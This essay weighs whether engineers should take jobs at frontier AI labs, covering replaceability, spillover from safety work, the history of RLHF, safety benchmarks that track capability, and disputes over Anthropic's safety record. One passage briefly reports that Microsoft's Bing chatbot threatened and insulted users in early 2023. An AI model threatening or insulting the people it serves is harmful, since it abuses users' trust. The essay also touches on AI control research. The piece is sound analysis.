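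### Would someone else have done it anyway?

People often argue that turning down a job at a lab changes nothing because labs have many applicants. If the next candidate would have cut the cost of running the code by 4% instead of 5%, turning down the job reduces the saving by one percentage point.

| Who takes the job | Units saved | To safety | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| This engineer | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
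| The next candidate | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Replacement greatly reduces the benefit and the harm of the engineer's work by the same proportion, so the ratio is still nine to one. An engineer can't consistently argue that somebody else would have done the harm while taking full credit for the 0.5 units that went to safety.

The table also leaves out what each person would do if the other took the job. If the engineer declines and builds evaluations at a nonprofit, those evaluations count in favor of declining. If the engineer accepts, the next candidate may join a competing lab and make its code more efficient. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak excuse for harmful work, partly because more work generally gets done when more talent is available. It adds that an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the runner-up.

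Replaceability is a better argument for taking the job when the next candidate would behave differently. Someone who worries about AI might report a broken safety test that the next candidate would ignore. But this applies only if the job lets them notice such problems and their manager will listen.

Some people think it is wrong to do harmful work even if someone else would certainly do it otherwise. Their objection is about moral responsibility, so it does not depend on estimates of what the next candidate would do.

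### Why computing isn't the same as risk

Nine units against one sounds terrible, but it doesn't show that the engineer increased the danger. Let *b* be how much one more unit of safety computing reduces risk, and *h* how much one more unit used elsewhere increases it:

Net reduction in risk = 0.5*b* − 4.5*h*

The engineer reduces risk overall if *b* is more than nine times *h*. This is possible because a safety experiment might reveal a serious flaw before launch, and much of the other computing is used to answer customers' questions rather than for training. If half of the 4.5 units do no harm, *b* has to be only 4.5 times *h*. But serving customers earns money that the lab can spend on training.

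If the safety team is short of supervisors rather than compute, *b* is close to zero, and the engineer would help more by running experiments than by reducing the compute they need.

Nobody knows *b* or *h*. People who expect current methods to work tend to think *b* is large, because they believe more safety research makes models behave better. People who expect those methods to fail on AI smarter than humans think *b* is small. So two engineers who agree on every number in the compute example can still make opposite choices about the job.

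### What happened with human feedback

The best-documented case of possible spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers worried about safety helped to develop. People compare two answers from a model, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If it gives the answers scores *r_A* and *r_B*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually:

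P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r_A* − *r_B*))

If two answers' scores differ by 2 points, the formula gives about an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as rewards. Nothing in the formula is specific to safety. People may prefer an answer because it refuses to help with a crime or because it is funnier, and the same code trains for both.

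OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a surge of investment. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that he still thought the work had been justified. He added that research on RLHF isn't automatically good and should address real problems in controlling AI.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that at least half of that was due to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly the critic defined AI investment. The critic put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%.

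| | Christiano | His critic |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner very advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Main reason for the difference | Another product would soon have revealed what these models could do | The new money went more directly into building very advanced AI, and Google and Microsoft began to race |
| How much RLHF mattered | Training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well | Nothing else available would have made a product that companies could safely release |

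These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, so the figure for RLHF is smaller. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its figure is about 4 to 8 weeks by the critic's numbers. Both men were guessing, and neither estimate includes RLHF's safety benefits.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. An outside commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternatives to RLHF were much worse than Christiano thought, but the guess is weak evidence.

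Christiano wrote that much of the safety research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundredth of the size it needed. He conceded that researchers could therefore have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked at a smaller scale. Before adding a feature to shared training code, an engineer can similarly ask whether the safety team needs it now or whether it will mainly help other teams until the models improve.

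He also thought the stronger criticism of people like him was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all, and that this criticism had little to do with RLHF.

### When a safety score measures general ability

If a safety score goes up whenever a model gets smarter, a lab can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on ordinary tests into one score for general capability, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, but others, such as some tests of bias, did not.

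These correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on certain safety tests, not that safety work made the models more capable. A test that correlates closely with capability can still measure something important, since a model that knows more facts may say fewer false things. But a lab would probably have made that progress without a safety team, so an engineer who spends a year on it may add very little.

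An engineer can apply the same idea to a single method. Suppose a new training method raises a model's safety score from 70 to 76 and its general capability score from 60 to 65. If other models with a capability score of 65 usually score 75 on the safety test, the capability gain predicts 5 of the 6 added safety points. If capability had stayed at 60, it would predict none of them. The comparison is rough because models with the same capability score can differ in many ways, but it is easy to make and helps identify methods that are labeled as safety work but mostly improve capability.

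### The case for refusing every lab job

Some people in AI safety tell engineers to turn down every job at a frontier lab. They argue that a lab's main product is research that brings more powerful AI closer, and that no lab has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people. In their view, most safety work at labs helps with the next release or gives the company an excuse to continue. They would rather engineers work at government institutes, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, or policy organizations.

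In 2024, Remmelt Ellen applied this argument to safety researchers at these labs in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He wrote that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products. He also thought research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities, and that other engineers make models more complex faster than anyone can learn to contain them.

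The usual reply is that labs have better resources for safety work. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. Bilal Chughtai, who was about to join a lab's safety team when he wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, adds that an insider's work can get into the finished model more directly. An outsider has to hope that someone at the lab reads their paper, thinks it is good enough to act on, and has time to do so.

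This reply is strong for work on production models, which outsiders can't access, and weaker for new ideas. Chughtai himself says that most promising approaches to AI safety started outside the labs, which adopted them later. His example is that Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

Better infrastructure is also less of an advantage than engineers might expect. A lab employee commenting on Chughtai's post wrote that the lab's software allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more annoying, and that avoiding it is often most productive. Another commenter replied that labs also give each researcher enough computing power to run many more small experiments.

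Working outside a lab doesn't eliminate spillover either, because labs use Inspect and read papers by nonprofits. A third commenter on Chughtai's post pointed out that lab-style safety research done elsewhere has many of the same drawbacks, including the risk that companies use the work for publicity. An engineer worried about spillover therefore has to consider the work as well as the employer.

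### Can engineers change a lab from inside?

Some people think that safety-minded engineers should join labs to influence them. One commenter who disagreed with Ellen argued that these engineers should consider even jobs making models more capable, because colleagues can easily dismiss a safety team's warnings but would take a fellow engineer's more seriously. If everyone worried about AI refuses to join, the labs will be staffed by the people who worry least about it.

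Ellen replied that this treats the decision as purely individual. If career advisers and a whole community of engineers refused together, they would send a public signal that one person's refusal can't. He directed much of his criticism at 80,000 Hours because it has a large audience and a job board that lists jobs at labs. Benjamin Hilton answered for 80,000 Hours that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

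Staff have had mixed success in influencing labs from inside. OpenAI's employees helped bring back Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave. The safety staff who left in 2024 had much less success getting what they wanted. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. His resignation got public attention, but that isn't evidence that it changed either company's plans.

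Junior engineers can expect even less influence. Labs may keep their most sensitive information from them, and anyone who speaks out publicly may lose access to the rest. Infrastructure engineers have an unusual advantage, since they may be able to see from the cluster's records how much computing power the safety team actually gets. 80,000 Hours thinks influencing a lab's culture should be a bonus rather than a main reason to join.

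Working at a lab can also change an engineer's views. Chughtai warns that people's views tend to move toward those of their colleagues, and that owning company shares can make it harder to think clearly about the risks. He suggests accepting before joining that this may happen. Views can also change for good reasons, and it is difficult for engineers to tell from inside which has happened to them.

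### Judging the role instead of the employer

80,000 Hours generally recommends against jobs whose main effect is to speed up progress toward AI that would transform society. It thinks safety, security and some policy jobs at labs can be among the most valuable. It advises readers to avoid most other lab jobs, including engineering jobs that make models more powerful and jobs in sales or fundraising, unless they trust the company enough to want to help it succeed.

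It also gives two reasons why moving faster isn't always worse. If progress slows while the chip supply keeps growing, AI could later improve very suddenly when someone uses all those chips at once. And if an unusually careful company stays ahead, it may reduce the risk from careless ones. Ellen doubts the first argument because demand from AI labs drives much of chip production. The second depends on which company is careful, and several companies could each claim to be the careful one.

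80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. This connection doesn't make its arguments wrong, and its guide includes many reasons not to work at Anthropic.

Judging each role separately fits the evidence better than refusing them all, because spillover varies so much from task to task. But this is difficult for applicants to do from a job advertisement, since even professional career advisers can misjudge a software job. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours about several lab jobs on its board, including product and support roles. It removed one, for a full-stack software engineer on a team that collected human data, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

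The same problem affects engineers who plan to join a lab's ordinary infrastructure team and transfer to safety later. They could spend 18 months on the work in the first row of the table above before doing any safety work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person makes little difference, because about 6,000 authors attended a single machine learning conference in 2021. But an engineer who makes a leading lab's training code 5% cheaper to run has far more effect than the average conference author. The plan makes most sense for someone who can start in a job on security or sandboxes.

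### The dispute over Anthropic

Much of this argument is now about Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually committed to safety. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public.

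Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety made three main charges against Anthropic: it warns about AI that improves itself but presents the technology to investors as an advantage, in February it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't all have signed for the same reasons, so the length of the list is better evidence that they distrust Anthropic than that they agree about the risks. Some signatories run competing AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety recruits engineers Anthropic might want to hire.

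Anthropic explained its change of policy in its policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Amodei defends the broader strategy in his November essay. He asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wants laws that would slow it down.

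Amodei and his critics agree that safety work helps Anthropic recruit. They disagree about whether the pressure this puts on other companies outweighs the acceleration of AI. Amodei's evidence comes from his own hiring experience. Testing his claim would require evidence on whether other companies adopted specific practices because they were losing candidates, and whether they would otherwise have done so much later.

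In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares says he is sure that a company building a dangerous technology with the excuse that others would build it less safely has a duty to do everything it can to end the race. He thinks Anthropic has not done this. He isn't sure whether building the technology for that reason can be right at all.

Both sides can find support in the comparison of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Anthropic came first, but with only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, also signed the statement against Anthropic. The ranking and his signature are consistent because a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic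 Versus Anthropic*.

An engineer's effect on risk depends on the specific job as well as the company. Securing Anthropic's sandboxes may reduce risk even if every charge in the statement is true. An engineer who makes its pre-training cheaper needs much more confidence in the company, because nearly all of the benefit depends on what Anthropic does with a stronger model.

### Questions to ask about a particular job

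Engineers can ask most of these questions in an interview, and it is better to ask a future teammate than a recruiter.

- **Which teams used the last three things this team built?** This says more than the job description. If the answer is mainly the pre-training team, the job has high spillover whatever its title is.
- **How much computing did the safety team use last quarter, and how much had the company promised it?** A company may refuse to give the numbers, but the team can still say whether it often waits for machines that it was supposed to have.
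- **When did a safety result last delay or change a release?** Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. A candidate should ask for an example like this and find out what the engineers' part in it was.
- **Can the company move me to other work?** A lab that can move product engineers to security, as Anthropic did, could just as easily move people in the other direction. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.
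- **What may I publish, and what may I say after I leave?** Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' financial interests to get them to sign agreements not to criticize the company. An engineer should read any such terms before accepting.
- **Could I afford to quit?** Savings outside the company help, and so do friends who don't work there.
- **What would I do instead?** An engineer with an offer from AISI has a real alternative to compare. For someone whose alternative is making online advertisements load faster, a lab job with low spillover is much easier to justify.

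Before starting, the engineer should also write down what would make them leave, such as a transfer to pre-training or a launch despite a failed safety test, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. After two years of good pay and likable colleagues, it will be tempting to change those conditions.
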